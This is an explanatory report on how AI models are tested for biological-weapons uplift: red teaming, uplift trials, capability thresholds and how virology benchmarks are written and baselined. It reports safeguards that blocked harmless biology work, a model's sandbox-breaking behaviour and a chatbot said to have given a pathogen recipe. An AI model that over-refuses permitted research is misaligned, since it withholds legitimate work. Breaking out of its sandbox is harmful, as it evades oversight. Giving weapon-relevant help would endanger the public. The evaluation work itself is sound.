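# Expertise for testing whether AI models help with biological weapons: who has it, how it is hired, and how it is shared safely

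## What a biosecurity evaluation of an AI model has to decide

Companies that build large AI models, and a few governments, run biosecurity evaluations to test how much those models could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluations draw on biology, laboratory practice, the history of weapons programmes and some idea of who might attempt an attack. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions.

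A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin (a poison that a living thing makes) that someone prepares and spreads to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring such weapons. Nearly every country has joined, but the convention has no inspectorate. Because it binds states rather than individuals, each member must use its own laws to forbid the same conduct by people on its territory.

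The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". It does not list forbidden organisms. The ban has to depend on purpose because peaceful and hostile work involve the same biology. A laboratory developing a vaccine must grow and study the target pathogen, and much of what its staff learn would also help an attacker. Specialists call such knowledge dual use.

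AI companies face dual use every day in the requests their models receive. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its public model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 because too many of them stopped harmless work. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 made about 40% fewer biology blocks in early testing than the version before it, but its filters still stop most biology research tasks. Organisations that need help with such tasks can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. A user's profession does not show whether a request is safe. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could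 support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic explained why it gives biology so much attention. It noted that a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper laboratory supplies have made getting materials less of a barrier. It also argued that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can respond when a user gets stuck, unlike a website. It described the overall risk as low in probability but high in impact.

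### Uplift, and why it needs a baseline

Evaluators want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually an internet search. A model gives no uplift if it only repeats information from a textbook the person already owns.

An evaluation that reports a ratio such as "fivefold uplift" also has to give the baseline success rate, the number of people likely to try, and the harm that one success could do. Suppose that 1,000 untrained people attempt a hard task. One succeeds with the internet alone, and five succeed with the model. On an easier task, 200 succeed without the model and all 1,000 succeed with it. Both gains are fivefold, but the model adds four successes on the hard task and 800 on the easier one. Four extra successes at making something that could start a pandemic would still be far worse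 than 800 at making something that could poison a single household.

Small experiments also can't reliably detect a difference when the baseline success rate is low. If the true success rates are 0.1% and 0.5%, a trial with 30 people in each group will record no success in either group about five times out of six. Testers can avoid this by awarding marks for partial progress, but then someone has to decide how many marks correspond to a real danger.

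A ratio can be hard to interpret without the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, looked at the trial that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic had set a fivefold gain as the threshold for significant additional risk. Five times 25% is 125%, so if 100% is the top score, no model could ever reach the threshold. The threshold would make sense on a scale that runs past 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Withholding the marking scheme may keep dangerous detail from spreading, but there is no obvious danger in publishing the range.

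### Three kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation. Specialists write questions and marking guides, and software, often another AI model, grades the answers. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring, since a model that fails the questions probably adds little risk. They found high scores much harder to interpret, because questions leave out most of the complications of real work.

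In red teaming, specialists question a model as an adversary would, to see what help it gives. AISI distinguished between taking the model through the known steps of a scenario and starting from a broad aim to see how far the model's help gets the specialist. With either method, someone who knows the field can tell useful answers from those that only sound useful. But the work is slow, and testers usually try each scenario only once.

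An uplift trial compares people working with an AI model with similar people working without it. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would make a plan fail. Someone who can write a plan may still be unable to build a weapon, so a few trials test laboratory work. Volunteers in these trials carry out proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skill as the dangerous ones. Anthropic's first laboratory trial, in 2024, had eight participants and basic procedures. It showed no uplift, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well too, and a trial of eight people is weak evidence either way.

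These methods differ as much in how long they take as in how rigorous they are. AISI estimated that automated tests would take a few days, a round with some red teaming one or two weeks, and full red teaming with a possible uplift trial several weeks. It planned to start with the automated tests and go further only where the results were worrying. Specialists therefore do most of their work in the last weeks before a release, when the company is waiting for an answer.

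### The levels that a result must meet

Evaluators have to compare a model's test score with a level of capability that calls for action. Two companies' levels recur throughout the debate. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines "High" and "Critical" levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's equivalents are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and it labels them CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

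| Level | Whom the model helps | What they could then do | What the company plans at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody at all if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, with no human involved, complete the whole making of a regulated or new one | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
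| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The company's "ASL-3" protections: filters on the model's use, vetted access, security for the model itself |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-funded team of trained scientists | Develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |

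The lower levels concern how many people could carry out an attack of a known kind. The upper levels concern kinds of attack that nobody, or only a handful of people, can yet carry out, and the companies associate them with much larger harms. OpenAI counts any harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people as "severe", and associates its Critical level with millions of deaths. Anthropic ties CB-2 to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

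None of the four definitions contains a success rate. OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful" help to novices, and the newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection is fair and applies equally to Anthropic's "significantly help", so both definitions leave the baseline problem unresolved.

The companies fix part of the comparison by naming a year. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic sets CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed year, the baseline would rise with the technology. Search engines now return answers written by AI models, so a control group with "only the internet" already gets some help from AI, which shrinks the measured uplift. But testers cannot give volunteers the internet of 2021, so someone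 has to estimate how much difference the changes since then make.

Anthropic's definition of CB-2 goes further and measures a model against human experts. A model reaches the level when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now a barrier to novel weapons. The definition considers a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but lacks one of a small number of world-leading specialists, for which Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example. To judge whether a model can replace such a specialist, an evaluator needs to know what the specialist contributes, and few people outside that group are well placed to say.

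These definitions also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May to fit the threat it had in mind more closely, and the current version of its policy dates from July. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August.

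### Who does the testing

Most evaluations happen inside the companies. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, again names the advisory group and the committee as reviewers. It is less clear who does the underlying work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), biological risk has its own lead in both accounts.

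Companies have a reason to find little risk, since a worrying result brings delay and restrictions. Ho and Berg suggested that outsiders' tests may therefore deserve more trust. Such outsiders include UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISSI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. Both can draw on what their governments know about hostile groups, which companies cannot easily learn for themselves. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, also has an interest in biological risk, but it has legal powers over the companies because it supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

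Third-party evaluators are not part of government or the AI companies. SecureBio, a non-profit, built a widely used set of questions on virology laboratory work, and the research institute RAND has compared dozens of models. These evaluators depend on the companies for access, and Ho and Berg noted that outside evaluators often cannot test the newest models before release.

All these bodies have difficulty with the last step, turning marks, transcripts and graded plans into a yes or a no. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that its newest model had not reached CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed the answer. Anthropic had gathered a good deal of data and then made a judgement. Better data would leave less to judgement, but a specialist would still have to decide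 whether a harmless task is an adequate substitute for a dangerous one, and whether an error in a plan would stop an attacker or only delay him by a week.

Very few people may be making that judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But it objected that the conclusion relied too heavily on a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave views on chemical weapons, and it urged Anthropic to recruit more.

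## The kinds of knowledge the work needs

Judging whether an AI model brings someone closer to a biological weapon takes at least seven kinds of expertise. Five of them have little to do with biology, so even excellent virologists would leave most of the questions below unanswered.

| Field | A question that needs this specialist | Where such people train | Roughly how long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
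| Pathogen biology and laboratory skill | Would the model's advice work in a real laboratory, and could the person asking carry it out? | University, hospital and public health laboratories | A PhD of four to six years, then several years of practice |
| Production and delivery | Does a success on a small scale bring anyone close to a usable weapon? | Vaccine and fermentation companies, government biodefence laboratories | A degree and five to ten years of work |
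| History of state and terrorist programmes | Does the model help with something that stopped earlier programmes? | Universities, archives, international inspection teams | A PhD of about five years, often with a foreign language |
| Intelligence on present actors | Does anyone exist who wants to do this and could use the help? | Intelligence agencies, police forces, defence ministries | Security vetting, then several years on the job |
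| Export control and proliferation | Would a supplier or an official stop the attempt early? | Licensing offices, customs services, treaty bodies | Three to five years on the job |
| Experimental design and statistics | Did the model cause the difference between two groups, and how large could the difference be? | University departments, clinical trials, educational testing | Two to six years of graduate study |
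| Getting a model to show its full ability | Did the model fail because it lacks the ability, or because of how the testers asked? | AI companies and testing institutes | A technical degree and a year or two of practice, with new techniques to learn for each generation of models |

The training times are rough estimates based on the usual length of degrees and first jobs. Firmer figures are scarce, and the best one comes from nuclear weapons work. Dennis reported in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that US national laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 such designers. Biology has no close equivalent, since the United States ended its offensive biological programme more than fifty years ago.

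### What each specialist adds

A virologist can often spot a step in a model's answer that would fail, because she has seen it fail. She may be worse at judging how a beginner would cope, since people forget what they once found hard. Production and delivery are separate fields, and a researcher who works with small samples has no reason to know either. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) published, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued that even a thorough knowledge of the civilian uses of pathogens does not easily turn into weapons expertise. If she is right, a civilian virologist can check the laboratory steps in a plan, but someone else has to check the rest.

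Historians and intelligence analysts help write the threat model, a description of who might attack, what skills and resources they would have, and what steps they would take. Historians know where earlier weapons programmes got stuck, and intelligence analysts may know whether anyone active today resembles the attacker in the test.

AI companies often leave this attacker vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they used terms such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" without explaining them. Four of the policies did not describe an attacker. One of the more detailed descriptions, from the company Magic, was of a cyberattacker who is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Zhang proposed that developers specify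 an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test a model. Testers need these details to choose the right volunteers, because a trial with first-year students is weak evidence of what a team of trained biologists could do.

Export control specialists know which equipment and materials need a licence and which orders make a supplier suspicious. A plan that biologists consider sound can still depend on a purchase that would alert the police.

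The last two kinds of specialist in the table keep the others from misreading the results. A biologist who gets a poor answer may conclude the model can't answer the question, when a better prompt, a search tool or more attempts would have produced a good answer. The number of attempts alone can decide the outcome. If a model answers a hard question correctly 3% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 14% in five attempts and 95% in a hundred.

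Zhang asked which of those numbers of attempts better fits the time and money of a real attacker. Someone who is good at prompting models needs help from someone who knows the attackers to answer that. A hundred attempts would be of little use to an attacker who could not pick out the one correct answer, so choosing the number also takes a biologist, who can judge how hard that would be.

### Tacit knowledge

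Much of what these people know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that they learned by practice or from colleagues and seldom wrote down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone could teach a beginner through written instructions alone. The opposite is explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document or computer file.

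Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, drawing on the sociologist Harry Collins, divided tacit knowledge into two kinds. A scientist could put the first kind into words if a colleague at the bench asked. The second is too complex or too unconscious for words, and people pass it on only by working together for a long time. The distinction matters for AI models because they learn largely from text. Their training data may include a tip that someone once typed into an online forum, but it probably doesn't include the feel of a delicate procedure. The boundary is uncertain, and models already do well on some written questions that specialists designed to test tacit knowledge.

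Scientific papers leave out much of what is needed to repeat an experiment. A controversial study of bird flu published in *Science* in 2012 ran to eight pages, but the experiment took ten years to prepare and another four to carry out, with a large team of researchers and technicians in one place. Policymakers worried that terrorists could repeat the work by reading the paper. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that they could not, citing those fourteen years of work.

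People can also lose tacit knowledge. In the early 2000s the US government tried to resume making a foam material for its Trident missile warheads, and found that many of the people who knew how had retired. The work was delayed and its costs rose.

Sometimes manufacturers build the skill into a machine instead. Dennis gave the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train their staff to use it. A specialist who learned a technique before it was automated may overestimate how hard it is for a beginner today. Evaluators therefore need people who have worked in a laboratory recently.

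### Evidence from nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide the clearest test of whether written knowledge is enough to build a weapon, because several countries tried to copy a design that already worked. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. The Soviet Union had some of Europe's best physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority. The copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), attribute this partly to the effort of producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, and partly to practical skills that Soviet engineers had to develop for themselves. Britain also took longer than the American project, although several British scientists had worked on it.

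Something similar happened in the United States when the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its designers could read everything that the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written down, but their first two tests failed. Dennis attributed the failures partly to the designers' wish to try new designs and partly to their inexperience, since none of them had built a weapon before.

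*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) combines such histories with interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers had computer simulations of up to a million lines of code, but insisted that they still needed human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if one generation of designers failed to train the next, a later one would have to do something close to reinventing the weapons.

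The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* calls the evidence strong but "not conclusive" and gives reasons not to overstate it: later programmes can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, engineers can bring relevant skills from civilian industry, and someone willing to take short cuts might manage a crude device. The point about civilian skills may matter more in biology, where far more people have had civilian training, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that such training carries over.

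Designing a weapon on paper is different from building one. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that they succeeded, but they never had to build it. Anthropic's planning trials also don't test whether participants could build a weapon.

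### Why biological programmes with money and staff fell short

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), and in a book of the same name two years later, that organisation and management largely decide whether a biological weapons programme succeeds. The book compares the American and Soviet programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground in 1995. She had spent two years in Kazakhstan studying what remained of the Soviet programme, and had interviewed American and Soviet scientists. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, praised this research even where it disagreed with her conclusions.

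The Soviet programme produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, but it achieved less than its budget and staff would suggest. The government had put its facilities far apart, and rival services competed for control. Scientists worked under rigid central plans and the threat of arrest, so they concentrated on following "correct" procedures and sometimes faked results. These conditions made it hard for them to learn from one another, which is how tacit knowledge spreads.

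American scientists had more freedom but did no better. Over almost three decades, the United States built up everything it needed to research, produce and test biological weapons, but it never developed one that suited its armed forces. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blamed poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and a lack of interest from those in charge.

The smaller programmes had the same troubles and fewer resources. Iraq began with reasonably good scientists but replaced many of them with party loyalists. Aum Shinrikyo had money and members willing to work on several agents, but it lost some of the skill it had built up when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention. Secrecy hurt every covert programme, because people who must hide their work cannot easily consult outsiders or even colleagues.

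Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of the Soviet programme, wrote about the worry in the 1990s that its scientists, having lost their funding, might sell their skills abroad. Her *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* argued that analysts poorly understood how such knowledge passes from one place to another. *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) called for ways to measure how far the scientists' tacit knowledge had eroded. Former weapons scientists whose skills have faded without practice are less dangerous but also less useful to an evaluator, and anyone who worked in the Soviet programme has been out of it for more than thirty years.

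### How much a few cases can prove

Five programmes are a small sample, and most of them had secrecy, bad management and technical difficulty all at once. The record cannot show how a well-managed secret programme would have fared, and any that stayed secret would be missing from it.

Cases of terrorism are rarer still. Bleek, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counted Aum Shinrikyo's programme and the anthrax letters of 2001 as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. The FBI attributed the letters to a US government biodefence scientist, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the letters involved expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. That fits the argument about tacit knowledge, but two cases are only weak evidence for it.

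Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in Eden and colleagues' roundtable, objected that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book never defined success. He noted that the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city, yet by the book's account the Soviet Union was still years away from testing an anthrax weapon on a large scale. An army wants a weapon that is predictable and spares its own troops, while a group that only wants to kill may not care. He also pointed out that the South African programme supplied weapons for assassinations, which was mainly what its government asked of it.

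This is the most damaging criticism for anyone applying the book to terrorism, because a programme can fail by military standards and still be dangerous. Hymans also asked how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as she described. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thought the same mismanagement made the programme a poor test of what genetic engineering could do under better management.

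The cases are also old. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, wondered whether the argument would still hold with new gene-editing tools. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered in the 2024 podcast that new tools, including AI, bring new problems that take new expertise to solve. The history of the polymerase chain reaction suggests that this is true at first but less so as the tool matures.

The cases do support Dennis's more modest claim that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. Evaluators can use these cases to choose which skills to test, but they have little basis in them for estimating a particular attempt's chance of success.

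### Which threats to test

The mix of specialists an evaluation needs depends on the threats it covers. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argued in February that AI safety work concentrates too heavily on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", one person who sets out to start a pandemic. The paper opens with a 2023 briefing where Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, showed officials at the White House complex a dozen test tubes. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration was weak evidence of uplift because Casagrande was already an expert.

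Hersman and Nelson objected that a test built around a pandemic virus cannot replace tests of other threats. Chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person each involve different technical steps. A model might be weak at virology and still give dangerous help with chemistry. They complained that some companies publish pandemic tests without saying whether the same models could aid a chemical or explosive attack, and suggested that a lack of classified data was part of the reason. They also thought the focus on individuals left states and terrorist groups under-examined, and warned that AI could help people evade export controls.

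The written policies are broader than this criticism implies. Zhang's comparison shows that Anthropic's policy covers "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Meta's includes well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds also cover chemical weapons. But a company can name a threat in its policy and still put little effort into testing for it, so the criticism may still be true of the tests.

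Defenders of the present emphasis can reply that pandemics dominate expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If an engineered pandemic would kill ten million people and a chemical attack would kill a thousand, the chemical attack would have to be 10,000 times as likely to have the same expected harm. Expert time is scarce, and on these numbers most of it should go to pandemics. Defenders can make a similar argument about states, which can hire their own scientists and so may gain less from a model. That argument is stronger for rich states than for others. As Zhang noted, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs".

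The reply about expected harm is persuasive on priorities, but it depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. With so few known attempts, a guess about the chance of a deliberate pandemic could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. The reply also treats the threats as separate, while Hersman and Nelson argued that they are connected. Someone who asks a model about a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company that watches only for pandemics could miss an early warning.

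Some of the effort should go to chemical risks, even if pandemics deserve most of it. A first set of chemical questions would cost far less than an uplift trial and would show whether a closer look is worthwhile. A chemist, rather than a virologist, should write the questions and judge the answers.

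## How specialists' knowledge becomes a test

Once evaluators have chosen which threats to cover, they turn what specialists know into questions and tasks that an AI model can attempt. They start with a threat model and end by judging the AI model against a capability level, such as OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1. In between, specialists choose the tasks, write the questions, check one another's work, take the test themselves to set an expert baseline, and often grade the AI model's answers. A weakness at any of these points can make the final score misleading, and readers can't detect the problem from the score alone.

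### From threat model to tasks

A useful threat model is specific enough to show which test to run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for how companies report chemical and biological evaluations, includes a sample threat model in which a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree tries to make one of the US government's most strictly controlled pathogens. The sample assumes that specialised laboratory techniques would stop many such groups. A model that explained those techniques at PhD level, in terms a beginner could follow, would therefore be worrying, so the evaluators test for that ability. If such groups usually fail instead because they can't get materials or keep a secret, even excellent laboratory questions won't test for the help that matters most.

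According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI similarly promises in its framework to have a threat model for every category of risk it tracks, and it tracks a category only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm.

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, a set of three papers from December 2025, describes in unusual detail how to organise the specialists who do this work. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) drafted an outline of an attack with bacteria and asked ten specialists to correct it. The specialists' current and past employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the US National Intelligence Council and a microbiology institute at the University of Birmingham. The corrected outline had nine categories, from the first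 decision to seek a weapon to avoiding detection, and 27 smaller parts.

The same ten people then broke the parts into 117 tasks. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or both. They also estimated how much an AI model could help with it. They left out anything that would apply equally to an attack with explosives, and focused on tasks that should still matter in five years. Ackerman and colleagues published the outline but share the ordered list of tasks only with vetted users.

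Ackerman and colleagues thought earlier question sets were weaker because their developers had skipped this work. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology but no structure that ties them to what an attacker would have to do. To show why this matters, they imagined a test of 100 questions in ten groups of ten. One model answers four questions correctly in every group and scores 40. Another answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the others, and scores 50.

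Suppose each group covers one stage of an attack. The model with 50 points would greatly help someone who already had the skills for the other five stages, but it would be of little use to a beginner who needed help with all ten. The total score doesn't show this difference, so someone who knows where attackers get stuck has to read the results group by group.

Hiring more staff cannot solve every problem at this step. As far as Ackerman and colleagues knew, nobody who had helped build such a test had ever planned or carried out a biological attack. So specialists have to reason from past cases, and a determined attacker might find a route that none of them thought of.

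Evaluators also have to decide how close their questions should come to the real danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), written by OpenAI staff, describes most of their biology tests as harmless proxies for the steps where an attacker would probably get stuck. But *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a harmless organism can be a poor substitute for one that armies once used as a weapon. Scientists have published less laboratory detail about the dangerous species, but historians have published more about its use in war. A model could therefore be better or worse with the real pathogen than its score on the substitute suggests. A microbiologist can judge whether two organisms require the same laboratory skill, but may not know how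 much text about each was in a model's training data.

### Writing and checking the questions

Question writing needs the most people. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, measures how well AI models can help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they had nearly six years on average. SecureBio found many of them through cold emails, although the project was hard to explain that way, and found more by talking to dozens of virologists at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. SecureBio counts 68 contributors, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the number of virologists at 57. The smaller number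 may leave out people whose questions SecureBio rejected, but neither account explains the difference.

The contributors drew on their own experiments to write more than 500 questions. A typical question describes a laboratory situation, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other virologists reviewed and edited each question, with neither writer nor reviewer knowing who the other was. Non-experts with a search engine then tried the questions, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

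More than a third of the specialists' work therefore never reached the test, and anyone planning a similar one should allow for that. If other virologists had not checked the answers, a model could have lost marks for a correct response. The non-experts were needed because the test would otherwise partly measure how well a model can search the web. SecureBio also left out a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous to write about, so a high score does not directly measure what a model knows about the most dangerous material.

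Tests with less input from laboratory scientists have had clear weaknesses. Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions read like a science quiz. They also doubted ProtocolQA, which asks the model to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

OpenAI tried to fix both problems in a question set called TroubleshootingBench. According to Wallace and colleagues, specialists with PhDs wrote protocols they had used themselves and nobody could find online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions by introducing a mistake in one step and describing the result. They focused on the physical steps, where tacit knowledge matters most. They submitted over 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after the specialists checked one another's work.

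The biothreat framework made question writing more systematic. Ackerman and colleagues assigned each of their 117 tasks to at least three question writers, including at least one specialist. Tasks where AI seemed likely to help most went to five writers, including at least two specialists. In total, seven specialists and eight non-specialists wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The non-specialists, such as graduate students, were included to ask what a beginner would ask. The researchers then cut the list to 1,361 by removing duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general. These later became 1,010 prompts for testing models.

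This method lets evaluators trace every question to a task and see which tasks have too few questions. VCT doesn't link its questions to tasks in this way, because its contributors wrote about whatever had gone wrong in their own laboratories. But VCT had eight or nine times as many specialists. Some tasks in the biothreat framework had only one specialist, and if that person misunderstood the task, the two non-specialists working on it were unlikely to notice. The framework also covers only bacteria so far, while much of the worry about pandemics concerns viruses.

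### The expert baseline

A model's score of 40% could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how specialists score on the same questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes a newer SecureBio test, lists "precisely specified human baselines" among its design principles. The precision matters because evaluators use "baseline" to mean several different things.

| Test | Whose score is the baseline | Baseline |
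|---|---|---|
| VCT | The average virologist, on questions in their own speciality | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set | The answer that most specialists chose, question by question | 80% |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set | One specialist at the 80th percentile | 63% |
| ProtocolQA with written answers | One specialist at the 80th percentile | 54% |
| OpenAI's long-form questions | Specialists, approximately | 20% |
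| WMDP, biology | Two people, reportedly | 60.5% |

The VCT figure looks surprisingly low, since the virologists could use the internet and answered only questions in their stated fields. AI Frontiers reports that they had not written or reviewed those questions. The format is part of the reason, because a question can have several correct answers and a person gets the mark only by choosing all of them and nothing else. Someone with an independent 74% chance of judging each of five statements correctly will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). SecureBio also suggested that a specialist may have learned to do things differently from the few virologists who agreed on the official answer.

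When SecureBio first reported results in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each on the questions that virologist had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any specialist who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

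OpenAI's tacit-knowledge set shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. OpenAI built it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and some answers are so obscure that a person might have to track down a paper's author to learn them. To get the 80% figure, OpenAI took the most common answer among its specialists for each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them. A specialist who did better than four out of five colleagues scored only 63%.

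Pooling alone can produce a gap of that size. If nine people each independently had a 63% chance of answering a question correctly, their majority vote would be right about 79% of the time. A model that scored 70% would score higher than most of the specialists but lower than the group. The better comparison depends on the threat model, because an attacker might find one knowledgeable friend but is very unlikely to have a panel of specialists to consult.

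The answer format can also change a baseline. AI Frontiers reported that specialists averaged 79% on ProtocolQA, which is multiple-choice. OpenAI adapted the questions to require short written answers, and a specialist at the 80th percentile then scored 54%. Choosing the right explanation from a list is apparently much easier than thinking of it. An attacker whose experiment has failed has no list to choose from, so the written version is probably the better test.

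The WMDP baseline is the weakest in the table. It comes from work at RAND and reportedly rests on the scores of two people. AI Frontiers rounded it to 60%, called it the baseline set by human experts, and compared it with a score of about 87% for OpenAI's o1. Two people's scores are weak evidence of how specialists in general would score. If two specialists are chosen at random, there is a one in four chance that both score below the specialists' median, the score that half of them fall below, and the same chance that both score above it. The median therefore lies between their two scores only half the time.

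### What twelve experts can establish

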